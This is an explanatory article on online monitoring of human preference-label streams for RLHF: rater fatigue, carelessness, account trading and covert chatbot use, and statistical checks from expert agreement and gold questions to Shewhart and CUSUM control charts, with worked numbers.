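# Online monitoring for drift and degradation in streams of human preference labels

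## How preference labels are produced and how their quality can fall

A preference label records which of a language model's two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. AI developers collect very large numbers of these labels to train models towards answers that people like and to judge whether a new model is better than an old one. The people who give the labels (raters) mostly work through outside companies (vendors), and their labels keep arriving for as long as a model is under development. Over that time a rater may tire, lose interest or hand the account to somebody else, and no single label is enough to reveal this. Online monitoring means checking labels as they arrive to detect such changes during collection. Manufacturers have used statistical charts since the 1920s to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. It is much less settled whether these charts and related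 Bayesian methods work on preference labels.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real prompt from a ChatGPT user, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of answers that ChatGPT generated. In the simplest version of the task, the rater chooses between two answers. Meta used this version for the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, picked one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

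Raters seldom work directly for the developer. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes open marketplaces for small tasks, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, from specialist data-labelling firms, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, iMerit and Karya. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection. The developer and vendor first agree on written instructions, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

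No developer can ask a person about every answer a model produces in training. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and under the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

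If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen; if one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The developer then tunes the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A small but steady distortion in the labels can survive all of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example in which a shift in some raters' judgement turns a 50% preference into 53%. The gap in reward changes by about 0.12. At the ideal end point of the final stage, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over its rival by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the factor is a little over three. These numbers are illustrative rather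 than measured, and real training only approximates this end point, but the example shows why a developer might care about an error too small to see in a week of one rater's work.

### Why the labels form a stream

Developers have to keep collecting labels because each generation of models writes differently, and a reward model trained on old answers can misjudge new ones. Raters therefore need to compare answers from the current model or a closely related one. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, including new comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds for Llama 3.

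Each contract leaves little time to notice faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, worth around $500,000, so if a fault takes three weeks to notice, half the contract has passed. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones and hopes to see the model improving by week four or five.

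The comparisons that raters judge also change as a model is developed. During Llama 2's development, Meta's raters marked a growing share of pairs as close calls, because better models more often produced two good answers. For Llama 3, Meta deliberately made prompts harder as the model improved. Anyone monitoring raters needs to track the item mix, meaning the make-up of the comparisons, because people agree less on close calls. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used Reddit posts, reports that researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest. A fall in agreement from 80% to 65% may therefore reflect harder comparisons rather than worse raters.

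The developer also has little information about how the labels were produced. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to analysis contain the prompt, the answers and the choice. These datasets often include time stamps, sometimes include rater identities, and almost never record the rater's breaks, workload or earlier reading that day. A developer with its own labelling site sees more. OpenAI built one for the summarisation project, with a separate profile for each rater, but most comparisons still went to a single person, and only 10–20% of a rater's questions came from a shared pool.

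Monitoring therefore depends on checks, which are labels the developer can score against a reference. The reference may be an expert's label, the rater's own earlier answer to the same question, or, for a gold question, an accepted answer that the monitoring party knows in advance.

### What can change

Drift is any lasting change in how a rater or a vendor labels, and degradation is drift that lowers quality. A change-point is the moment when the process that produces the labels changes, which can happen for very different reasons.

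Fatigue is the most familiar cause of falling label quality. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also analysed the session records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small images in sequence. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but 18 workers lost more than 10 percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so difficulty does not explain the drops. One of the 18 was close to perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for some twenty images and then returned to the earlier level. A lapse that short hardly counts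 as drift, and a slow monitor would flag it only after it had ended.

Loss of care can be much more abrupt. A third worker in the same records made almost no mistakes for about 120 images, and then their accuracy collapsed. One contractor who rated chatbots told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, about paying no attention and choosing at random, or picking the worst answer on purpose. Random choices pull agreement with an expert towards 50%, whereas deliberately bad ones can push it below 50%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some share of the items with care (the effort rate, η) and guesses at random on the rest.

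Raters can also slowly come to read the guidelines differently, even when they work just as hard. OpenAI's summarisation team called this "labeler drift". To guard against it, the team included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred one over the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which annotators marked phrasings in research papers as annoying or not, contains a possible example of a changing standard. One annotator marked 5.6% of phrasings as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, and the rate was flat within each batch. The annotator switched to "annoying" on only two of 80 hidden repeats, so the evidence is weak. If the standard did change, it changed abruptly between sittings rather than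 gradually.

Sometimes a different person takes over a labeller's account and inherits its track record. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts at Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. One worker in Kenya described labelling through a Canadian's account for half the earnings. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it checks behavioural signals for fraud. It is hard to tell how much labelling is done through traded accounts, because some offers are scams. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it.

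A rater may also stay on a project but let a chatbot do the judging. Cox found that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs over this. Mercor, the vendor for two of the contractors interviewed, forbids it by contract. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference data for reward models, allowed its annotators to consult frontier language models. For monitoring, the problem would be an unannounced switch from human to chatbot judgment.

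All of a vendor's raters can also shift at once. For example, if the vendor revises its guidance, they might all begin to favour shorter answers. They would still agree with one another, so comparing them would not reveal the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that shared working conditions could have a similar effect, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

### Bad, worse, or just different

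A rater who does poorly against an outside standard has not necessarily become worse than in their own past work. Several of the 18 workers whom Mou and colleagues picked out were near chance for most of the session, which with ten image categories means about 10% correct. They seem to have clicked at random throughout. An entry test should catch such raters, but a method that searches for change may not, because their accuracy changed little. Conversely, a rater who slips from 90% to 80% may still be the best in the team. A ranking of raters would hide that fall, while a chart of the rater's own checks could show it.

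Some raters disagree with the others because their preferences differ. Preference tasks usually have no true answer, and Liu and colleagues stress that two careful people may legitimately prefer different things. A rater who likes short answers may disagree with the majority for months without giving a single careless label.

Not every unusual label reflects a point of view, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's choice of which annotators to remove can therefore change many verdicts, but this result does not establish that the new verdicts were closer to what people really think.

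Real ambiguity and inattentive labelling can occur in the same project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Most of their disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which the paper attributes to real ambiguity in indirect political language. But two of the three also gave increasingly long runs of identical labels in the later batches, which suggests they were labelling automatically rather than judging each tweet.

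### Why not clean the data afterwards?

A developer who waits until collection ends to remove poor labels can examine the whole record, including everything that followed a change, and take as long as the schedule allows. By then, however, there are fewer ways to fix a problem. OpenAI's summarisation team found that filtering labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them, and excluding raters with poorer agreement did not help. While collection is still running, a developer can also talk to the rater, clarify an instruction, send the items to someone else, or stop buying more of the same labels.

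The trained model's performance is a poor way to detect a fall in label quality. Liu and colleagues describe it as a delayed and noisy signal that mixes the work of all the raters.

Pooled figures can also mislead. In the Setswana project, chance-corrected agreement, where 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Agreement over the whole campaign was 76, which is conventionally rated "excellent". The steepest drop, almost 18 points, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Anyone checking each batch would have had reason to intervene with two batches, about 1,000 tweets, still to label.

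### False alarms, delay and base rates

Monitoring can raise false alarms and detect problems late, as a kitchen smoke alarm can. An alarm set off by toast is a false alarm. The detection delay is the time between the first flame and the siren, and the base rate is the share of homes that have a fire in a given year. A more sensitive device shortens the delay but is set off by toast more often. Where fires are rare, most alarms will be false even if the device never misses a fire. For example, in a block of 1,000 flats with two fires a year and one toast alarm per flat every two years, two of the roughly 502 alarms each year are real. The share of alarms that point to a real event is the alarm precision.

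In rater monitoring, a false alarm is a signal of change when nothing has changed, and the base rate is the share of raters (or vendors) whose quality falls in a given period. Detection delay can be measured in checks or in labels. If one label in ten is a check, a delay of 30 checks means that about 300 labels have gone into the training data before the alarm. A more sensitive alarm shortens the delay, but the developer will then more often question, retrain or dismiss raters who did nothing wrong.

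## What a check reveals when there is no right answer

A control chart plots a number. In a factory, this may be the diameter of a bolt, which anyone with a gauge can measure. For a rater, the nearest equivalent is the share of checks passed, such as how often the rater picks the same answer as an expert. But careful people can disagree, so a failed check is not necessarily a mistake. Interpreting a falling pass rate therefore requires a model of how the rater and the expert each choose.

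### From care to agreement

Liu and colleagues start from the effort rate η, the share of items judged with care. A guessing rater picks answer A half the time. A careful one picks it with probability p, which is near 0 or 1 when one answer is plainly better and near 1/2 when the comparison is a close call. Overall, the rater picks A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Carelessness thus pulls every choice towards a coin toss. The expert picks A with probability p_e and never guesses. The two agree if both pick A or both pick B. Write the rater's probability of picking A as 1/2 + a and the expert's as 1/2 + b. If they judge independently, they agree with probability

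(1/2 + a)(1/2 + b) + (1/2 − a)(1/2 − b) = 1/2 + 2ab

Here a is η(p − 1/2) and b is p_e − 1/2. Putting these in gives

P(agree) = (1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

The number c describes one comparison, as seen by one rater and one expert. If both lean towards A with probability 0.9, c is 0.64 and a careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If either is evenly torn, c is zero, and the check cannot distinguish care from guessing. If they lean in opposite directions, c is negative, and a careful rater fails more often than one who tosses a coin. Averaging c over all the comparisons gives c̄, and the pass rate becomes

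P(agree) = (1 + c̄η)/2

So c̄ is high only when the comparisons are clear and the expert and the rater share preferences.

If c̄ is 0.6, a fully careful rater (η = 1) agrees with the expert on 80% of checks. If the rater starts guessing on half the items, η falls to 0.5 and agreement falls to 65%. A rater who guessed on every item would still agree on 50%, so agreement differs by only 30 percentage points between full care and none.

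A c̄ of 0.6 is probably somewhat high. It corresponds to the 80% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached on their easiest summary comparisons, while the 65% on their hardest would imply 0.3. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, reports human agreement approaching 80% on 300 comparisons, above the 60–75% range it uses as a benchmark. Agreement is far lower in MultiPref, a preference dataset with labels from both crowd workers and screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that its two experts on an item disagree 50.1% of the time. MultiPref allows ties, so the experts may still have agreed more often than chance would produce.

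### Closer comparisons look like a careless rater

In the formula, c̄ and η appear only as a product. Halving either one has exactly the same effect on the pass rate.

| Situation | c̄ | η | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater, usual comparisons | 0.6 | 1 | 80% |
| Rater guesses on half the items | 0.6 | 0.5 | 65% |
| Careful rater, closer comparisons | 0.3 | 1 | 65% |
| Rater guesses on a quarter, easier comparisons | 0.8 | 0.75 | 80% |

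The second and third rows look identical on a chart, and collecting more checks of the same kind would not distinguish them. The last row shows the opposite danger, where easier work hides a real loss of care. Liu and colleagues prove that average agreement contains all the information about η in the agreement record, but only if the developer already knows c̄.

A change in the item mix can be large enough to matter. Suppose c is 0.8 for clear pairs and 0.2 for close calls. If the share of clear pairs drops from two-thirds to one-sixth, c̄ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the careful rater still agrees with the expert on 90% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones. A rater who became careless would agree less often on both kinds, so a chart that corrects for item difficulty can help tell the two cases apart.

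An appendix to *Llama 2* (2023) breaks Meta's preference data into 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to about 249,000. Over those weeks, close calls increased "dramatically" and the share of pairs marked significantly better fell. Meta also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. It used a reward model to score answers to each batch's prompts, and took the decline in scores from batch to batch as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. Agreement would probably have fallen over that period even if every rater had stayed equally careful.

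Meta attributed the rise in close calls to its improving models, which is plausible. The closeness marks alone cannot establish this, because raters may also tick "unsure" more often when they are tired, and Meta was adding raters throughout. A developer who wants to measure the mix of easy and hard items needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the raters being monitored.

Subject matter can shift agreement as much as model quality does. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labels for TikTok, pairs of annotators agreed 56–69% of the time on contested groups of topics and over 90% of the time on clear-cut ones. A rater's agreement rate could therefore fall by more than 20 percentage points after a move from clear-cut to contested topics, even if the rater was just as careful.

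### How many expert checks it takes

Liu and colleagues ask how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one whose η has dropped to, say, 0.8 or 0.9. There are two possible errors, passing a careless rater and failing a careful one. However clever the test, the two error probabilities add up to at least

(1/2)e^(−nD)

where n is the number of inspected labels and D measures how different the two kinds of rater look on an average label. If most comparisons are close calls, D is tiny and n has to be large. On three of their four datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), bringing this minimum down to a reasonable level took roughly 100 to 500 labels. On the fourth, Skywork, it took far fewer, because most of the preferences were clear.

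These are best-case figures, since the calculation assumes the tester knows the true preference probability for every pair. They were also calculated from datasets, without observing real raters. The preference probabilities came from a reward model for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from human scores for HelpSteer, and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback. The reward model used for Skywork had been trained on that dataset, which may make the preferences in it look clearer than they would to a person. The range of 100 to 500 therefore indicates only the order of magnitude.

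In the running example, an ordinary test with a fixed number of checks and a 5% chance of each type of error needs a little over 90 checks to tell 80% agreement from 65%. If c̄ starts at 0.3, the same fall in η lowers agreement only from 65% to 57.5%, and detecting it takes about 450 checks. Detecting a smaller fall, from η = 1 to η = 0.8 at the original c̄, takes about 530. If one label in ten is a check, even the easiest of these cases requires more than 900 labels.

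Liu and colleagues conclude that weekly expert monitoring is infeasible for a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week. A company that could pay experts to inspect several hundred of those labels could hire them to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts. The formula already has this problem because it treats the expert as fixed. If the expert tires, or a colleague with different tastes takes over, c̄ changes and the rater appears to have changed. The MultiPref experts' disagreements suggest that a handover could matter a good deal, since a check depends on the verdict for a single item. Such disagreement is easy to overlook in aggregate results. *Whose Gold?* found that expert and crowd labels ranked the competing models in exactly the same order.

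### Gold questions

A developer can save the expert's time by reusing items with a settled answer. Toloka's *Guide* (2022), written for customers of the labelling platform, describes the usual method, in which many annotators (perhaps ten) label a sample of items and the platform turns those on which they all agree into gold questions. This selects easy items. In the TikTok study, for example, an independent expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of 120 items, but on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

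Easy questions are very good at catching pure guessing. If a careful rater gets 98% of gold questions right, one who guesses on half of them gets 74%. By the same standard as before, about 17 checks are enough to tell the two raters apart, compared with more than 90 expert checks in the running example.

This advantage depends on the rater being equally likely to take care on every item, which Liu and colleagues assume for simplicity. Real raters may well take more care on some items than on others. A glance is enough to pick the better answer in an easy pair, but a rater who only glances at two long, competent answers is guessing. A rater who stops reading closely could therefore still answer every gold question correctly while their labels on hard pairs, often the ones the developer most needs, become worthless. Raters may also learn to recognise gold questions, which miss any change of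 taste that affects only contested items.

A related check shows annotators two identical answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were, and they gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgements. The same annotators agreed less with one another about ordinary pairs, particularly on meaning. Passing such a check therefore shows that an annotator was paying attention, but not that they judged ordinary pairs well. In a preference task, the check also requires a "no difference" option.

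Gold questions also suffer from small numbers. Toloka tested them on film reviews whose true sentiment was known. Annotators' scores on gold questions correlated with their true accuracy at only 0.33, while their agreement with the majority correlated at 0.96. Toloka attributes the gap mostly to quantity, since the data held about 17,000 gold answers and 67,000 ordinary ones, and many annotators had seen very few gold questions. Toloka's guide also gives R² values of 0.24 and 0.66, which do not match the squared correlations of 0.11 and 0.92, but majority agreement is well ahead on both measures. However, everyone can tell whether most film reviews are positive or negative, and majority agreement should be a weaker guide where tastes differ.

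### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues' own proposal is to repeat some items and see whether the rater gives the same answer. This removes differences in taste between rater and expert, and it costs one extra label per check. If the rater guesses, the two answers match half the time. If the rater takes care, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest wavering. Together these give

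P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the expert formula with 1 − δ in place of c̄, so repeats are more informative than expert checks whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. Liu and colleagues think this is likely, because a committed rater should be consistent over time. They use δ = 0.02 in their main illustration of how monitoring affects pay. At that value, a fall in η from 1 to 0.5 lowers the match rate from 99% to about 75%, and about 17 repeats would be enough to detect the drop.

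The case for repeats depends heavily on δ, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If they were careful both times, 1 − δ is 0.36, well below the running example's c̄ of 0.6. Detecting the same fall in η would then take about 300 repeats.

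That estimate comes from 75 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be changes from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. Answers were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where no repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point similarity scale, even after a long delay and with the answers in reverse order. But those ratings measured similarity, not preference, and "within one point" is a lenient standard. A developer would have to measure δ on its own task before relying on repeats.

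Liu and colleagues argue that repeats avoid the item-mix problem, because the match rate depends on δ and not on how evenly a comparison divides people. This holds if each person firmly prefers one answer, even when the population is closely split. If individuals waver too, a careful rater who picks A with probability p will give matching answers with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.6 that is 52%, which is also the rate for an expert with the same leanings. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants kept to the same side in 73.9% of cases where they had first called an answer "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to settle whether closer comparisons make repeats less consistent, but the difference is in that direction.

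The formula also assumes that a rater is careful on both answers or on neither. If the rater instead decides each time whether to pay attention, both answers are careful with probability η², and the match rate at η = 0.5 is 62% instead of 75%. The formula does suit one useful case, when the rater answered an item carefully before any decline and sees it again afterwards. But a developer who applies it to items repeated within the same careless week would judge the rater worse than they are.

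An annotator can be consistent and still give poor labels. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and who may be very consistent from one test to the next while measuring something the developer did not ask about. If the annotator adopted that reading last month, comparing repeated labels collected since then would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently for different groups.

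Some lazy strategies are also perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will pass every repeat if the order stays the same, but fail every one if the developer swaps the two answers. The guesser in Liu and colleagues' model picks at random, and repeats catch that kind of carelessness best.

Conversely, a conscientious rater may fail a repeat because they have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 finding that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave almost random answers. They accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier, particularly when one is clearly better. On questions of values, though, inconsistency may be due more to the question than to the rater's lack of effort.

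### Comparing raters with one another

Agreement between two people yields only a product, but agreement among three can yield the separate factors. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use this to estimate workers' error rates without any gold questions. Three workers answer the same yes-or-no tasks, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, all below one half. If they make their mistakes independently, workers 1 and 2 agree with probability

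q₁₂ = 1/2 + 2(1/2 − e₁)(1/2 − e₂)

and likewise for the other two pairs. Three observed agreement rates are enough to find three unknown error rates:

e₁ = 1/2 − √[(q₁₂ − 1/2)(q₁₃ − 1/2) / (2(q₂₃ − 1/2))]

For example, if worker 1 agrees with each of the other workers 74% of the time, and the others agree with each other 68% of the time, worker 1's error rate is 10% and each of the others has an error rate of 20%.

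The method's main contribution is a confidence interval around each estimate. A worker with one error in three tasks and another with ten in thirty have the same estimated error rate, but the case for removing the second is much stronger. Joglekar and colleagues suggest removing a worker only if the lower end of the interval is above the acceptable error rate. To evaluate a worker in a group of more than three, they combine the others into two "super-workers", each of which gives the majority answer of its members.

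They tested the intervals on image comparisons, image filtering and student grading. For random groups of three workers, they counted how often the interval contained a worker's actual error rate. In the two image datasets, this happened at least as often as the stated confidence level. In the grading data, the intervals fell somewhat short at confidence levels below 70%, and treating easy and hard tasks separately fixed this. With seven workers, the intervals were conservative throughout. These results are reassuring because the method assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which was false in all three datasets, since everyone made more mistakes on the hard tasks.

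This method needs more data than gold questions do. In Joglekar and colleagues' simulations with three workers, the estimated error rate was off by 5.5 percentage points on average after 200 shared tasks, and by 3 points after 500. Estimates this accurate can separate a random clicker from a good worker, but a small decline in accuracy takes longer to detect. All three workers must also label the same items, whereas OpenAI's summarisation project sent most comparisons to a single person.

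This method counts departures from a correct answer as errors, but a preference may have no correct answer. A careful rater with minority tastes would receive a high error rate, and the method would still miss a shift across the whole team. Comparing raters does partly protect against the item-mix problem. If one rater's agreement with colleagues drops while the colleagues still agree with one another on the same items, harder comparisons are an unlikely cause. They are an obvious possible cause if everyone's agreement drops at once.

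Toloka recommends interpreting peer agreement and gold question scores together. Low gold scores with high agreement suggest that the annotators have misunderstood the instructions. High gold scores with low agreement suggest that the gold questions are too easy.

### A reward model as the reference

A developer that already has a reward model can compare every label with the model's prediction at almost no cost. The agreement formula still applies, with the model in the expert's place, but c̄ is low. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched raters' choices on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs. The rate was 80.7% when raters marked one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they were unsure or saw a negligible difference. If those raters were fully careful, the overall rate of 63.2% implies a c̄ of about 0.26.

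A larger number of checks can make up for this. With c̄ at 0.26, a fall in η from 1 to 0.5 lowers agreement from about 63% to 57%, and detecting it takes roughly 600 labels. The expert in the running example needed only about 90 checks, but checked one label in ten, so detection took more than 900 labels. On these assumptions, the weaker check would be quicker because it covers every label.

A reward model used as the reference would also go wrong in ways that an expert might not. It can misjudge a new model's answers, so every rater might appear to decline together after an update. It also learns from the raters' labels, so if a team's standard shifts slowly and the developer keeps retraining, the reference will shift too. It may be a poor guide to individual taste as well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models correctly predicted people's choices between answers to their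 own questions only 58.8% of the time.

A general-purpose language model used as the judge has its own bias. *Whose Gold?* tested three such judges on human preference labels, and all three agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Language models also tend to agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP*, the rate was more than 90% for models and nearly 80% for people. A rater who secretly used a chatbot to judge might therefore score higher on this check than before, and a chart designed to detect only falling agreement would miss the switch.

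## Shewhart and CUSUM charts for a single rater

After choosing a type of check, a developer has to decide how many failures should raise an alarm. In the last section's running example, a careful rater disagrees with the expert on 20% of checks, and one who guesses on half the items disagrees on 35%. If the expert checks 50 of a rater's 1,000 weekly labels, a careful rater will average 10 disagreements a week, but 13 or 14 is not unusual. The chart should not raise an alarm in such weeks, but it still has to detect a rise in the disagreement rate to 35%.

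### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart tests each batch separately and raises an alarm if the result falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the normal average.

For a weekly batch of 50 checks with a 20% disagreement rate, the average number of disagreements is 50 × 0.20 = 10 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 2.83. The upper limit is 10 + 3 × 2.83 = 18.5, so the chart raises an alarm at 19 or more.

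Under the binomial distribution, an unchanged rater has a 0.25% chance of reaching 19 in any week. That averages one false alarm in about 400 weeks, or an average run length (ARL) of about 20,000 checks. A false alarm can come much sooner, because the chance is the same every week, and about 12% of unchanged raters would have one in their first year. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread in simulations of charts set for roughly one false alarm in 200 observations. In every setting, a tenth of the false alarms came within about 40 observations.

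If the disagreement rate rises to 35%, the weekly average becomes 17.5 disagreements, which is still below the limit. The chance of 19 or more in a week is then 38%, so the average delay is 1/0.38, or about 2.6 weeks. Over those 132 checks, the developer accepts about 2,640 labels. About 6% of such declines would raise no alarm within six weeks, the length of a typical small contract.

The Shewhart chart's main weakness is that it ignores earlier batches. Four weeks with 16, 18, 17 and 18 disagreements raise no alarm, although a careful rater has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 16 or more four weeks running.

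### The CUSUM chart

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total W, which starts at zero and changes after every check:

W = max(0, W + s)

The score s is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 35% disagreement rate than at 20%:

- for a disagreement, s = ln(0.35/0.20) = +0.56
- for an agreement, s = ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.21

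The chart raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Here are ten checks, four of them disagreements:

| Check | Result | Score | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | −0.21 | 0 |
| 2 | Disagree | +0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Agree | −0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Agree | −0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5 | Agree | −0.21 | 0 |
| 6 | Disagree | +0.56 | 0.56 |
| 7 | Disagree | +0.56 | 1.12 |
| 8 | Agree | −0.21 | 0.91 |
| 9 | Disagree | +0.56 | 1.47 |
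| 10 | Agree | −0.21 | 1.26 |

At checks 1 and 5 the total would have gone below zero, so the formula resets it to zero. Without this floor, a rater with a year of good work would build up a large negative total, and a later decline would have to cancel it before the chart could raise an alarm.

The scores come from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of the 1940s, which adds up the same logarithms until the total crosses an upper or a lower limit, then chooses between the two rates. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and follow one of the two distributions throughout. Wald's test suits a rater who has been either careful or careless from the start. Page's floor in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence favours "careful", which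 allows for a change at any time.

### Calculating the ARL and the delay

At a 20% disagreement rate, the average score is 0.20 × 0.560 − 0.80 × 0.208 = −0.0542, so the total tends to fall back to zero. At 35%, the average score is +0.0609, so the total tends to climb.

The ARL follows from a short argument. When nothing has changed, the average of e^s is exactly 1, because 0.20 × 1.75 + 0.80 × 0.8125 = 1. A check therefore leaves e^W the same on average, but lowers W by 0.0542, so e^W − W grows by 0.0542 per check. The floor hardly affects this, because e^W − W is almost flat near zero. This quantity starts at 1 and is about e^h − h when the alarm comes. Dividing the total growth by the growth per check gives

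ARL ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0542

After the rise to 35%, the average of e^−s is 1, and the same argument applied to e^−W + W gives

delay ≈ (h + e^−h − 1) / 0.0609

With h = 7, the ARL is about 20,000 checks, the same as the Shewhart chart's, and the delay is about 99 checks. The CUSUM detects the change in about 2 weeks instead of 2.6, after about 2,000 labels instead of 2,640. The rater is guessing on half the items, so about 1,000 of those labels are random.

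The formulas assume that W lands exactly on the threshold, but it usually goes slightly past it. Allowing for this overshoot lowers the threshold needed to about 6.7 and leaves the delay at about 99 checks.

The ARL in the first formula grows exponentially with h, so the developer can reduce false alarms with a fairly small increase in delay. Doubling the ARL to 40,000 checks requires raising h by about ln 2, or 0.69, which adds about 11 checks to the delay.

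Both delays are for a change at the start of a week, when W is zero. If the change comes midweek, the Shewhart chart detects it more slowly, because the first batch includes careful work done before the change. The CUSUM detects it slightly faster, because W is often already above zero. If the change is equally likely at any point in the week, the delays are roughly 140 checks for the Shewhart chart and 90 for the CUSUM.

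Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, make a similar comparison for a factory with a 1% defect rate and slight correlation between neighbouring items. When both charts are set to allow about 17,000 items between false alarms, a Shewhart chart on batches of 100 takes 871 items to detect a rise to 2.5%, while a CUSUM tuned to that rise takes 473. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that, for independent items, updating a CUSUM after every item is also better than updating it after each batch.

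### Smaller declines and the break-even rate

The developer has to choose what size of decline to tune the CUSUM for. Suppose the disagreement rate rises only to 27%, which in the running example means that the rater guesses on about 23% of items. The Shewhart chart then has a 5.9% chance of an alarm each week, and its average delay is 17 weeks. A CUSUM tuned to 27% has scores of +0.300 and −0.092. At an ARL of 20,000 checks, its threshold is about 5.6 and its delay is 325 checks, or 6.5 weeks. Both delays are longer than a six-week contract. The developer accepts 6,500 labels before the CUSUM's alarm and about 17,000 before the Shewhart chart's.

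The table gives the average number of checks before an alarm at several disagreement rates. The CUSUM figures come from the same approximation, adapted to each rate.

| True disagreement rate | Shewhart, weekly batches | CUSUM tuned to 35% | CUSUM tuned to 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 19,900 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 1,740 | 910 | 560 |
| 27% | 850 | 430 | 325 |
| 35% | 132 | 99 | 116 |
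| 50% | 52 | 38 | 52 |

Tuning the CUSUM to the smaller decline looks like the better choice. It then needs 17 more checks to detect a rise in the rate to 35%, but about 100 fewer for a rise to 27% and 350 fewer for a rise to 25%.

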